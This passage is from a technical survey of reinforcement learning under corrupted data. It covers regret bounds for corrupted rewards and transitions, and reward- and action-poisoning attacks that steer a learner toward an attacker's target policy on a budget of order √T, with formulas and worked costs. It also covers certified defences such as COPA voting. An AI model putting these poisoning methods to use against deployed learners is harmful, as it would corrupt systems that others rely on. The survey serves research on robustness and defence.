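In linear MDPs, none of the algorithms that Wei and colleagues compare is both computationally efficient and guaranteed a regret of order √T + Cᵃ. Lykouris and colleagues' bound is of order √T + C²√T, which is vacuous for 10,000 episodes even when C is 10. Wei and colleagues apply their model selection to two kinds of base learner. With least-squares value iteration, the algorithm is efficient and its regret is of order √T + Cʳ, where Cʳ is the root-mean-square measure of corruption. With a method that clips the data in many directions of feature space, the regret is of order √T + Cᵃ, but the algorithm is computationally inefficient and its regret grows rapidly with the number of features.

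The efficient algorithm's regret bound depends on how the adversary spreads the corruption. If it spreads a Cᵃ of 100 evenly over 10,000 episodes, both bounds are 200. If it concentrates the same total on 100 episodes, the efficient algorithm's bound rises to 1,100. In general, Cʳ can be as large as √(CᵃT) when no episode's corruption exceeds 1. Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of standard least-squares algorithms can have regret of order √(CT) with only C corrupted episodes, so the larger bound is not just a weakness of the proof.

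Another approach is to give less weight to uncertain samples, the technique that removed a square root from the offline bounds. Ye and colleagues use it in an online learner that estimates a transition model by maximum likelihood and then acts optimistically.

### When only the rewards change

Corrupted rewards are much easier to handle than corrupted transitions. In an adversarial MDP, the rewards may change completely in every episode while the transition probabilities stay fixed. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the adversary can base each episode's losses on the learner's algorithm and past episodes, but not on the current episode's random draws. The learner sees only the losses at the state-action pairs it visits.

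This setting has no single set of true rewards, so regret compares the learner with the fixed policy that would have done best over the actual sequence of rewards. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order HS√(AT). This is only a factor of √S above the best known lower bound, which holds even when rewards are fixed. Arbitrary changes to the rewards therefore add little to regret measured this way.

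The result also gives a guarantee against poisoned rewards. If the adversary changes the value of every policy by at most cₜ in episode t, the total rewards of the learner and the comparison policy each change by at most C over all episodes. Regret measured in true rewards therefore exceeds regret measured in altered rewards by at most 2C, so it is still of order √T + C. The learner does not need to know C. Like other guarantees in terms of C, this one does not cover an interceptor whose realised corruption is small, as in the attacks with a budget of order √T.

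*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives a single algorithm whose regret is of order √T for arbitrary losses but only log²T if the losses in all episodes come from the same distribution and the best policy is unique. With a corruption of C, the regret has the form U + √(UC), where U is the bound without corruption. If U is 100 and C is 400, this gives 300. However, U is proportional to S⁴ when the learner sees only the losses it incurs, so the log²T bound may be smaller than the √T bound only after a very large number of episodes.

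Linear MDPs are harder here too. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists a nearly optimal regret rate of √T for learners with a simulator and a rate of T^(8/9) for a method without one. At T = 10,000 episodes, √T is 100 and T^(8/9) is about 3,600.

Chen and colleagues' bound separates reward corruption from transition corruption. Against an adversary who commits before seeing the learner's policy, the part of the regret due to corruption is (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ), where Cʳ and Cᵖ are their totals for reward and transition corruption. If the adversary alters only rewards, this is Cʳ, so the growth is quadratic only when transitions are corrupted. The factor 1 + Cᵖ appears to arise because, when transition corruption is too large, the procedure that evaluates the policies does not finish on time and has to restart.

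### Why adversarial transitions make the horizon exponential

When transitions are fixed, a policy reaches each state with the same probability in every episode. A learner can estimate these probabilities and use them with the rewards it sees to work out how other policies would have done. If the transitions change, data from one episode may be no help in predicting which states a policy would reach in the next.

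Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, show how bad this can get with an example that resembles a combination lock. It has a good state, a bad state and a secret sequence of H actions. The agent stays in the good state as long as it follows the sequence, but one wrong action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The adversary swaps the roles of the two states at random at every step of every episode, so seeing the state does not tell the agent whether it has made a mistake. The agent can learn only from the loss at the end, which is only slightly lower on average if the whole sequence was right.

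Ten actions and four steps give 10,000 possible sequences. If the transitions were fixed, the agent could learn the right action for one step at a time by backing up values, with 2 × 10 × 4 = 80 action-values to estimate. With the swaps, it has to treat each complete sequence as a separate arm of a bandit with Aᴴ arms. Regret in a bandit with M arms is of order √(MT), so here it is of order √(AᴴT). For a larger number of states S, Schlisselberg and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order √(AᴴST), up to logarithms and powers of H.

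This rate is for regret measured against policies that use only the current state and step. When transitions change between episodes, a policy that remembers earlier steps may do better. Suppose the two-place example has more than two steps, and the adversary swaps the effects of "stay" and "move" in half of the episodes. An agent can tell which kind of episode it is in by remembering what its first action did, but not always from its current place and the step number alone.

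Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that regret against these history-dependent policies can grow more slowly than T even if the adversary chooses new transitions in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the rate as √((SA)ᴴT), and Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their own algorithm's regret. The base of the exponential is now SA because a history records a state and an action at each step, and a policy may respond differently to each of the roughly (SA)ᴴ histories.

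With two states, two actions and two steps per episode, √((SA)ᴴT) is 400 after 10,000 episodes. With ten steps per episode, it is about 102,000, which is more than the 100,000 the learner could lose if every reward lay between 0 and 1. Sublinear regret is possible in principle, but for long episodes the number of episodes required is impractically large.

Regret grows exponentially because the learner cannot see all of an episode's transition probabilities. If it could see them afterwards, it could calculate how every policy would have performed. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the regret against policies without memory is then polynomial in H, even if the learner still sees only the losses it incurs. However, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved in 2013 that achieving sublinear regret under adversarial transitions is computationally hard even with full information.

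These results are consistent with the √T + C bound for corrupted transitions because the two measure regret against different policies. The √T + C bound compares the learner with the best policy for the true environment, and it grows in proportion to T if the adversary corrupts a constant share of the episodes. The results here compare the learner with the best policy for the transitions that actually occurred. This comparison is more relevant if the adversary really changed where actions lead. If it only falsified the learner's records, doing well under the altered transitions may be of little use.

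### Transitions that are adversarial at only a few steps

An environment may be stable except at a few vulnerable points, such as one unreliable router in a network. A bound in terms of total corruption C is then of little help, because an adversary who controls one step per episode can make C proportional to T. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead let the adversary choose the losses at every step and freely choose the transitions at Λ fixed steps in each episode. The transitions at the remaining steps are unknown but do not change.

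The algorithm splits the probability of reaching a state into a factor that depends only on the policy and a factor that the adversary controls. Suppose the adversary controls the first transition in the two-place example, and the policy moves from the west with probability 0.7. The agent then reaches the east by moving with probability 0.7 times the chance that a move succeeds. That chance may be 0.8 in one episode and 0 in the next, and the learner treats it as part of the changing loss. The learner can then optimise over the policy's factor with the methods for adversarial rewards.

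If all Λ adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner competes with memoryless policies, the leading term of the regret bound is H√(S³A^(Λ+1)T). For consecutive steps and history-dependent policies, the theorem gives H√(S^(Λ+2)A^(Λ+1)T), although the paper's introduction has one fewer factor of S under the square root. If the steps are scattered, the bound is HS^Λ√(SA^(Λ+1)T). All three bounds are exponential in the number of adversarial steps rather than in the horizon H.

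Suppose there are two states, two actions and a million episodes of 40 steps each, with losses between 0 and 1 per step. The learner can lose at most 40 million, but √(AᴴST) is about 1.5 billion if all transitions are adversarial. If only one step is adversarial, the full bound for policies without memory is about 5.3 million. Most of this comes from a term for learning the stable transitions, and the leading term above contributes only about 230,000.

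The algorithm requires the learner to know which steps are adversarial. A learner that does not know can run one copy for each possible set of Λ steps and learn which copy does best, but each copy gets useful feedback only when it plays. This reduction adds a regret term of order T^(2/3), or about 460 for 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for √T. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this is optimal. The algorithm for policies without memory is also computationally inefficient, while the one for history-dependent policies runs in time polynomial in S^Λ and A^Λ.

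### Policy gradients under a constant fraction of corrupted episodes

If an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the episodes, C grows in proportion to T and no learner can have sublinear regret. The learner then aims for a policy whose suboptimality is small when ε is small. The bound of √T + C still gives an average loss of order ε, ignoring S, A and H, but it assumes that the adversary chooses its corruption before each episode. In the policy-gradient paper by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can choose after seeing each action and its result.

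Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly to increase its expected reward. The natural policy gradient, which Zhang and colleagues analyse, collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, fits a linear function to the observed returns, and makes actions with high fitted values more likely. Rewards are discounted, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon H.

The method turns out to be robust without modification if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. With enough episodes, the corrupted fraction ε adds a squared error of order ε to the fit, so the error in the policy is of order √ε. In the tabular case, the suboptimality is at most of order

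H^(5/2) · √(Aκε),

where κ is the relative condition number, here comparing the states the best policy visits with a distribution from which the learner can start its episodes. The algorithm does not need to know ε. It does need an exploratory starting distribution, so that κ is small.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within Hε/2 of the best. This lower bound has no factor of d, unlike the offline lower bound of Hdε. The upper bound does not grow directly with d either, because κ can be as small as 1, but κ can be of order d if the learner must spread its starting points evenly over all d directions of feature space.

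With H = 20, two actions, κ = 1 and ε = 1 per cent, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is about 250. No policy can earn more than 20, so the upper bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.006 per cent. The guarantee is far weaker without an exploratory starting distribution. A version that explores by itself has an error of order d²ε^(1/7), which is about 52 for ten features and ε = 1 per cent, before other factors are included.

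If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the learner needs a filter. Zhang and colleagues replace ordinary regression with SEVER, which finds the direction in which the samples' influences on the fit vary most, removes the samples that are extreme in that direction, and repeats until the variation is acceptable. The guarantee weakens from √ε to ε^(1/4), which is a change from 0.1 to about 0.32 when ε is 1 per cent.

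In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, the filter worked much better than this guarantee suggests. The adversary controlled 1 per cent of the episodes, reversed the sign of their rewards and multiplied them by a factor of up to 64, tuned against each algorithm. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard policy gradient method, failed completely in all six tasks. The filtered version did about as well as TRPO does without an attack. With a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards, but one trained with the filtered version still learned to run forwards.

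On the humanoid robot, TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4 without a filter, in line with the theorem for bounded rewards. The filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew, so the attacks most harmful to TRPO were also the easiest to detect. The experiments used three random seeds and only this family of attacks, so they do not show how well the filter would work against an adversary who designs false data to pass it.

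### Q-learning with corrupted rewards

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action-value after each step, using the observed reward and the highest estimated value in the next state. In the asynchronous version, a fixed policy chooses the actions and the learner updates only the state-action pair it has just visited. Maity and Mitra (2026) study this version in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. At each step, with probability ε, an adversary can replace the reward with any value, but it cannot alter the transitions.

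The algorithm keeps the past rewards for each state-action pair and estimates their mean with a trimmed average, which limits the effect of extreme values. Because this average can still occasionally fail, the algorithm also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which it narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the largest error in any action-value is of order 1/√T + √ε, ignoring other factors. The first term is the usual rate for Q-learning without corruption. The bound holds both for independent samples and for a single continuous run, where successive states are correlated. The algorithm requires ε as an input to the trimmed average, but it does not require the variance of the rewards.

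Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order √ε is unavoidable in their setting, because true rewards need only have finite mean and variance and so can also be extreme. Suppose ε is 1 per cent. In one environment, the true reward for some action is always 0, and the adversary replaces it with 10 whenever it can. In another, the true reward is 10 about 1 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise, and the adversary replaces it with 0 whenever it can. The recorded rewards look the same in both cases, but the true means are 0 and about 0.1, which is √ε. If all rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the same construction would produce a difference of only about 0.01.

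This adversary is weaker than one who edits a dataset in that it cannot choose which rewards it may replace. At every step it has the same probability of being allowed to replace the reward, so it cannot concentrate its budget on the rarest state-action pair. On average, only a fraction ε of that pair's rewards are false, whereas the offline adversary could raise the fraction to dε.

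## Steering an online learner with a budget of order √T

An interceptor who makes a target policy π† look optimal has to act only when the learner tries something else, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. The total alteration the interceptor actually makes therefore grows no faster than the learner's regret, which is of order √T for a good learner. This is consistent with guarantees of order √T + C, because C also counts alterations that the interceptor was ready to make but never had to.

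### Paying only for departures

Suppose the altered feedback is what the learner would see in some fixed false environment, where the target action is worth at least Δ more than any other action at every state and step. A step at which the learner takes a different action is a departure. In the false environment π† is optimal, and the regret in an episode is the expected sum of the values that the learner gives up at its departures. Each departure gives up at least Δ, so

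Δ × (expected number of departures) ≤ regret in the false environment.

The learner's guarantee holds for every environment of a certain class, including the false one if it belongs to that class. If the guarantee limits regret to R, the learner departs at most R/Δ times on average. An interceptor who spends at most c on each departure, and nothing otherwise, has an expected cost of at most cR/Δ. The better the learner, the cheaper the attack. (If the interceptor may alter only actions, or only rewards within their legal range, some targets have no such false environment, and the argument does not apply to them.)

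The attacker keeps the number of interventions low by leaving the target action alone. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes an attack that does change the target action. Whenever the learner chooses the optimal action, the interceptor substitutes the target action, and vice versa. The learner comes to prefer π†, but the interceptor must then intervene at almost every step, so the number of interventions can grow in proportion to T. The attack also does no damage, because an agent that chooses the target action performs the optimal one.

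Bounding how often a learner departs from the target policy requires a bound on its regret, which many practical learners lack. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares non-adaptive attacks, whose false rewards depend only on the current step, with adaptive attacks, whose false rewards also depend on the learner's progress. Under mild conditions, adaptive attacks can impose a target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, whereas non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many.

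### Changing the action and the reward together

When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues alter both the learner's action and its reward. If the learner departs from π†, the interceptor replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. Following π† and departing from it then lead to the same distribution of next states, so they differ only in the immediate reward, which is 0 for a departure and the target action's own reward otherwise. The gap Δ is therefore at least μ_min, the smallest mean reward of a target action in any state. The interceptor does not need to know anything about the rewards or transitions.

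Their Theorem 2 covers any suboptimal target and any learner whose regret without an attack is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order √T · H^α for some α ≥ 1. With the same probability, the number of substituted actions and the total change to the rewards are each at most of order

√T · H^α / μ_min,

up to logarithms, and the learner takes the target action at all the remaining steps. Rangi and colleagues leave the dependence on S and A out of this expression.

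In the two-place example, suppose that every episode starts in the west and the target policy is always to stay. Whenever the agent tries to move, the interceptor makes it stay and reports a reward of 0 instead of 0.5. At the first step, moving then appears to be worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 1.0 for staying. With a regret of 566 over 10,000 episodes, the agent tries to move at most about 1,130 times. Each attempt costs the interceptor 1 for the substitution and 0.5 for the false reward, or about 1,700 in total. Because the environment only ever receives "stay", the agent earns 1.0 instead of 1.1 in every episode and loses 1,000 overall. Over a million episodes, the cost rises tenfold to about 17,000 and the loss rises a hundredfold to 100,000.

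The factor 1/μ_min can delay this advantage for a long time. With five states, ten actions, 20 steps per episode and a μ_min of 0.1, the best tabular rate, √(SAH³T), gives a bound on departures of about 6,300√T, ignoring constants. The learner takes only 20T steps, so the bound is vacuous until T exceeds about 100,000 episodes. A single state whose target action has a low reward is enough to cause this, even if the agent rarely visits that state.

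### Falsifying rewards in an unknown environment

An interceptor who may report rewards of any size can leave the actions alone. It then has to outweigh whatever the learner might gain later in the episode by departing. Rangi and colleagues avoid learning the transition probabilities by assuming the worst about them. Their interceptor maintains a lower confidence bound L and an upper confidence bound U on the mean reward of each state-action pair. When the learner departs at state s and step h, it reports

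L(s, π†(s)) − ε − (H − h) · (max U − min L),

where the maximum and minimum are over all pairs and ε is a margin that the attacker chooses. No policy can earn more than (H − h) · max U in the rest of the episode, and π† earns at least (H − h) · min L. The departure therefore looks worse than the target action by at least ε, wherever it leads.

Suppose the interceptor in the two-place example has learned all the mean rewards and sets ε to 0.5. If the agent moves from the west at the first step, the interceptor reports 0.5 − 0.5 − (1.0 − 0.1) = −0.9 instead of 0.2, a change of 1.1. An interceptor who also knew that moves succeed four times in five could achieve the same margin by reporting −0.4, a change of 0.6. In a 20-step episode with mean rewards spread between 0 and 1, the false reward at the first step is below −18.

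Theorem 3 assumes that mean rewards lie in a known interval and that the noise around them has light tails. For the same class of learners and large enough T, the number of false rewards is at most of order √T · H^α/ε, and their total size is at most of order

√T · H^(α+1) · (ε + √log(HSAT))/ε.

The extra factor of H compared with Theorem 2 arises because each false reward must outweigh up to H later rewards. In the combined attack, substituting the action removes the differences in later rewards.

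The proof of this theorem needs more than the learner's usual guarantee in two places. First, the false rewards lie far outside the range of true rewards, so a guarantee for rewards within that range does not cover them, and a learner that knows the range can clip them. Second, the false rewards change between episodes as the interceptor updates L and U, but the proof uses a regret bound that holds only for a fixed environment. Theorem 2 avoids both problems because its attack is equivalent to a fixed false environment with rewards in the legal range.

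### Using some learners to attack others

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker finishes exploring before the attack starts, so it can present a fixed false environment. L learners take turns in the same environment for T steps each, such as virtual assistants that each learn a similar task. The attacker uses the early learners to gather data and imposes π† on the rest.

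During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip of 0 or 1. A learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies must then try every action in every state many times. If it rarely tried some action, it would behave almost the same way whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and it would fail in one of the two cases. The argument assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability, which is not true in the two-place example if all episodes start in the west.

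The attacker then lowers the reward for each departure by a fixed amount. If it knew the environment, the smallest sufficient reduction for action a in state s would be

Q^π†(s, a) − V^π†(s) + ε/μ(s),

or zero if this is negative. Here μ(s) is the discounted share of time spent in s by the policy that takes a there and otherwise follows π†, and ε is the margin by which π† must beat every other policy over a whole episode. If the policy spends only 1 per cent of its time in s, the last term is 100ε, because a penalty that the learner rarely incurs must be large to affect its return. The attacker computes a reduction that is sufficient in every environment consistent with its data, and stops exploring when this exceeds the ideal reduction by at most a chosen amount m.

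Rakhsha and colleagues bound the attack's average cost per step, including a penalty for each departure from the target policy. Rangi and colleagues convert this bound to a total of T log L + L√T for L learners that each run for T steps, up to constants and logarithms in T. With T = 10,000 and L = 1,000, the first term is about 69,000 and the second is 100,000. With ten learners, the terms are about 23,000 and 1,000, so the first term, which comes from exploration, dominates. The attack is useless against a single learner because it alters every reward that an exploratory learner receives. The theorem's guarantee fails with probability at most 4p, and its limit on the number of exploratory learners is never below 8 ln(1/p), which is about 24 for p = 0.05.

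Rangi and colleagues can attack the learners one at a time with a total budget of order L√T. Their attack doesn't require learning the transitions, but it uses larger false rewards and relies on the questionable step about drift. Rakhsha and colleagues need only the ordinary guarantee for a fixed environment, but that guarantee must also hold for rewards that may lie outside the usual range.

### Changing actions alone

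An interceptor who cannot change the rewards has to discourage departures from the target policy π† by replacing them with worse actions. Liu and Lai prove that this works if, at every state and step, some action is worse than the target action when the agent follows π† afterwards. Let Δ_min be the smallest difference, across states and steps, between the value of the target action and that of the worst action. An interceptor who knows the environment replaces every departure with the worst action, so each departure is worse than the target action by at least Δ_min, and the expected number of substitutions is at most R/Δ_min.

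In the two-place example, this attack cannot make the agent stay in the west at the first step, because the target action, staying, is already the worst one. It is worth 1.0, while moving is worth 1.1. The attack becomes possible with a third action, "wait", which gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. At the first step in the west, waiting is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the interceptor turns every attempted move into a wait, moving looks worse than staying by 0.5.

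An interceptor that does not know the environment has to find the worst actions by experiment. When the learner departs from π†, the interceptor substitutes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H, and otherwise the action with the lowest confidence bound on its value. To estimate an action's value under π†, it uses episodes in which every later step followed π†, and divides the rewards by the probability that its own random choices would produce such an episode. With ten steps per episode, this multiplies the rewards by a weight of at most (10/9)⁹, or about 2.6. If the interceptor chose between the target and the suspected worst action with equal probability, the weight could reach 2⁹ = 512, and the estimates would be very noisy. However, using the suspected worst action with probability only 1/H makes the gap H times smaller, so the learner may depart H times as often.

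This environment also drifts as the interceptor's estimates change. To handle this, Liu and Lai explicitly assume that the learner has small dynamic regret, which compares each episode's policy with the best policy for that episode's altered environment. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary no-regret learning. The table lists the attacks, where R is the learner's regret bound (dynamic regret in the last row).

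| Attack | What it alters | What the attacker knows in advance | Cost, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangi and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Actions and rewards, within the legal range | Nothing | R/μ_min |
| Rangi and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Rewards, without limit | Range of mean rewards, noise level | R(H + ε)/ε |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Rewards of L learners, without limit | Noise level, starting distribution | T + L√T |
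| Liu and Lai, known environment | Actions | Rewards and transitions | R/Δ_min |
| Liu and Lai, unknown environment | Actions | Nothing | HR/Δ_min + SAH⁴/Δ_min² |

Liu and Lai also analyse UCB-H, a popular optimistic version of Q-learning, without the assumption about dynamic regret. They prove that their attack needs a budget of only order log T, because many learners have far less than √T regret when the best action is clearly better than the rest, and the attack makes the target clearly better. The adversary's budget in the bandit example of the section on corruption and regret grew logarithmically in the same way.

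Liu and Lai attacked UCB-H and two other optimistic learners in simulations with ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode and a billion episodes. The attack budget used grew like log T for all three learners, and the attacker without prior knowledge did almost as well as one who knew the environment and used the same substitution probabilities. The constants in the theorems are too large to explain these results. Mean rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ_min was at most 0.6. In the general theorem for unknown environments, the term for finding the worst actions is then more than 12 billion, which exceeds the 10 billion steps the learner took.

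### Why a guarantee of √T + C does not stop the attack

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues has regret of order √T + C without knowing C, yet an attack budget of order √T is enough to make it follow a bad policy in almost every episode. The two results are compatible because they measure the attack differently.

Suppose T is 10,000 and each episode lasts one step. The best action gives an average reward of 0.8 and the target action gives 0.5. Whenever the learner takes the best action, the interceptor lowers the reward by 0.5, so the best action appears to give 0.3 on average. The learner takes the best action 100 times and the target action 9,900 times.

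| | Alterations the learner received | Alterations the interceptor was ready to make |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total change | 50 (realised cost) | 5,000 (C) |
| √T plus the total change | 150 | 5,100 |

The learner's true regret is 0.3 × 9,900 = 2,970. A guarantee of √T plus the realised cost would limit regret to 150, so it would be false. The guarantee in terms of C holds, because its limit is 5,100. With a million episodes and 1,000 departures, the realised cost is 500 and C is 500,000.

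A fixed false environment that does not change the apparent value of the target policy π† cannot violate the guarantee. If π† earns g less per episode than the best policy, the attack must lower the best policy's apparent value by more than g to make π† look best. In the units of Wei and colleagues, where no episode earns more than 1, the corruption cₜ in an episode is at least as large as the change in any policy's value. C is therefore at least gT, which is the most the learner can lose by following π† in every episode.

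This accounting requires the learner to be unpredictable. An adversary who can predict every action needs to plan alterations only for the actions the learner will take, so C in the example would be only 50, while the regret would still be 2,970. Therefore, no deterministic learner can have regret of order √T + C when C is unknown. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing at random among its base learners.

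### Whether a smaller budget could be enough

Rangi and colleagues claim that their budget of order √T is the least possible, meaning that no attack with a budget of smaller order works against every learner with √T regret. A logarithmic budget can still be enough against a particular learner, as it is for UCB-H. Their argument uses a learner from Chen and colleagues whose regret is of order √T + C² under an attack with budget C. If C grows more slowly than √T, this regret grows more slowly than T, so the learner cannot follow a policy that loses a fixed amount in a constant share of the episodes.

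Rangi and colleagues cite the wrong algorithm in their argument, BARBAR-RL, whose guarantee does not cover an interceptor who sees every action. Chen and colleagues give a different algorithm for that case. Unlike BARBAR-RL, it eliminates policies for good, but only on much stronger evidence, and the best policy survives as long as the corruption is at most of order √(HT). Its regret is of order √T + C², so the argument can use it instead.

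How corruption is measured poses a more serious difficulty. Chen and colleagues count the largest change over all states and actions, so for a fixed false environment C is of order T and the bound of √T + C² is vacuous. The argument therefore needs an adversary who chooses each alteration after seeing the learner's action and leaves all other actions unaltered. The largest change is then the one the learner experienced. Substituting an action changes the transition probabilities by at most 2 in total and the mean reward by at most 1, so C is at most about three times the realised cost.

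An adversary who sees the learner's actions is consistent with this reading, and Rangi and colleagues rely on the reading without stating it. If the theorem of Chen and colleagues holds for realised changes, the claim that √T is the smallest possible budget is correct.

### What a learner gains by knowing the budget

For one-step episodes, a calculation supports the claim and shows what a learner can achieve when it knows the realised budget. Suppose the good action always gives a reward of 1, the target action always gives 0.5, and T is 10,000. The learner assumes the adversary can change rewards by at most B = 200 in total. It adds 200/n to the average reward of an action it has tried n times and takes the action with the higher sum. An interceptor reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner takes the good action, until its budget runs out.

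| | Clean data | Budget of 200 | Budget of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the learner takes the good action | About 9,620 | At least 9,600 | About 380 |
| Amount the interceptor spends | 0 | 200 | About 380 |
| Regret | About 190 | At most 200 | About 4,800 |

The bonus offsets a budget of 200, so the good action's sum never falls below 1. The target action's sum falls below 1 after 400 trials, and the learner then stops choosing it. With a budget of 400, the good action looks worse than the target after about 380 false zeros, and the interceptor has enough budget left to keep it looking worse until the end.

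The learner loses 190 on clean data because it tries the worse action 380 times as a safeguard, losing 0.5 each time. When the interceptor makes the good action look worthless, the learner also tries that action 380 times, and each trial uses 1 unit of the interceptor's budget. In general, if a learner's regret in this false environment is at most R, it takes the good action at most R/0.5 = 2R times, so an interceptor with a budget of 2R can make it follow the target in all the other episodes. To withstand a realised cost of C, a learner must therefore accept a regret of at least C/2 in some environments with no adversary.

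A learner that knows C can accept only the regret needed to withstand it, but one that does not know C must choose B in advance. If B is about √T, the learner withstands any realised cost up to √T, and its regret on clean data remains of order √T, apart from a factor for the number of actions. This confirms that, for one-step episodes, no attack with a smaller budget works against every learner with √T regret. A larger B protects against larger attacks but increases regret on clean data.

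No learner can keep its regret to order √T plus the realised cost for every unknown C. Such a learner would have regret of order √T in the false environment, so a realised cost of order √T would be enough to make it lose about T/2. Adapting to an unknown C, in Wei and colleagues' sense, is possible only because their adversary must commit before it sees the action. An interceptor who waits to see the action can steer any learner with √T regret by falsifying rewards in a smaller share of episodes the longer it trains. False rewards in at most 2 per cent of episodes are enough to steer a learner with a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes, and at most 0.2 per cent are enough when the regret is 1,000 over a million episodes.

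## Certificates for a trained policy

A certificate gives a numerical guarantee for one policy trained on one dataset. It may guarantee that no attacker who alters up to 13 episodes can change the policy's action in a given state, or that no such attacker can push its return below 20. The guarantees described so far are of little use for deciding how far to trust a particular policy, because they cover every environment of some class and most hold only up to constants that nobody has calculated. Calculating a certificate also doesn't require linear structure or any assumption about coverage.

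A certificate compares the trained policy with the one that clean data would have produced, and that policy may be poor. A learner that ignored its data and always took the same action would have a perfect certificate. Certificates therefore do not conflict with the lower bound of order Hdε, which applies to the loss relative to the best policy.

### Splitting the data and voting

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. Its method, also called COPA, divides the episodes into disjoint parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. A false episode can then affect only one policy. The rule that assigns an episode to a part must depend on that episode alone, since otherwise an attacker might reshuffle all the parts by inserting a single episode. For video games, COPA adds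 up the pixel values of every frame in the episode, divides the sum by the number of parts, and uses the remainder to choose the part.

COPA counts adding or removing an episode as one alteration. Replacing an episode counts as two, because the original and its replacement may belong to different parts. Counted this way, k alterations change at most k votes.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and the agent can go forward, wait or go back.

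| Action | Votes on clean data | After 13 changed votes | After 14 changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 36 | 23 | 22 |
| Wait | 10 | 23 | 24 |
| Back | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The attack that needs the fewest changes turns votes for going forward into votes for waiting, because each such change reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 13 changes the vote is tied, and a fixed order of actions breaks the tie, here in favour of going forward. The certificate is therefore 13 alterations, which means 13 added episodes or six replaced ones. If the order favoured waiting, the certificate would be 12 alterations.

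This calculation assumes that a single false episode gives the attacker full control over the policy trained on that part of the dataset. The assumption is very cautious, since each of the 50 parts of the Freeway dataset used by Wu and colleagues has about 2,400 episodes. Wu and colleagues prove that no larger certificate would hold for every learning algorithm, but their proof uses an algorithm that copies whichever recorded action has the highest reward. A real algorithm may withstand many more false episodes.

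With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote gives a certificate of at most 25, however large the dataset is. Using more parts raises this limit, but each policy then trains on less data. Wu and colleagues tested COPA on a driving simulation and two Atari games, Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, and Breakout, where it bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks. The results below are for 50 parts and deep Q-networks (DQN), a standard method that learns action-values with a neural network.

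| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with ordinary training | 12.00 | 97.60 | 28.90 |
| Return with voting | 10.95 | 60.25 | 29.05 |
| Mean certificate per action | 16.78 | 2.07 | 7.16 |

Going forward is usually right in Freeway, so the policies tend to agree. In Breakout the right action changes quickly and majorities are small. It is uncertain how much voting lowers the return in Breakout, because the return with ordinary training had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs.

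Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from several recent states, to protect the agent when the current vote is close. In one of their examples, six policies split three to three, so changing one vote can change the action. Over the last seven states, however, the same action has 36 of the 42 votes, and the attacker needs to control three policies to change it. This method works only if the right action tends to stay the same for a while. With a window of four states, the return rose slightly in Freeway, to 11.65, but fell to 14.95 in Breakout and 13.43 in the driving task.

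### From one action to a whole episode

An action certificate applies to one state. In a deterministic environment, an attack no larger than the smallest certificate along the agent's path leaves the whole episode unchanged. A larger attack may change the action at one step and take the agent into states it would not otherwise have reached, which the certificates for the original path do not cover.

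COPA handles this by searching a tree of possible episodes. It starts with no alterations, which gives a single path, and raises k until a second action becomes possible somewhere. It follows both branches to the end, then raises k again until another action becomes possible. The lowest return on any branch is the certified return for that k. In the example above, waiting becomes possible at 14 alterations, and going back, which starts with only four votes, becomes possible at 17.

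The tree can grow exponentially, since two actions at each of 20 steps give about a million paths. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, in which the DQN policies earn just 4 and 2 points without an attack. They could search the driving task in full because its episodes last 30 steps. The search also requires the environment to be deterministic, and it requires a simulator or other access to the environment, which an offline learner may not have. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling could extend the search to random environments, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

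The certified return may also be lower than any real attack could force, because the search allows a different set of k policies to be corrupted at each step. A real attacker with k alterations controls the same k policies throughout the episode.

### Certificates from differential privacy

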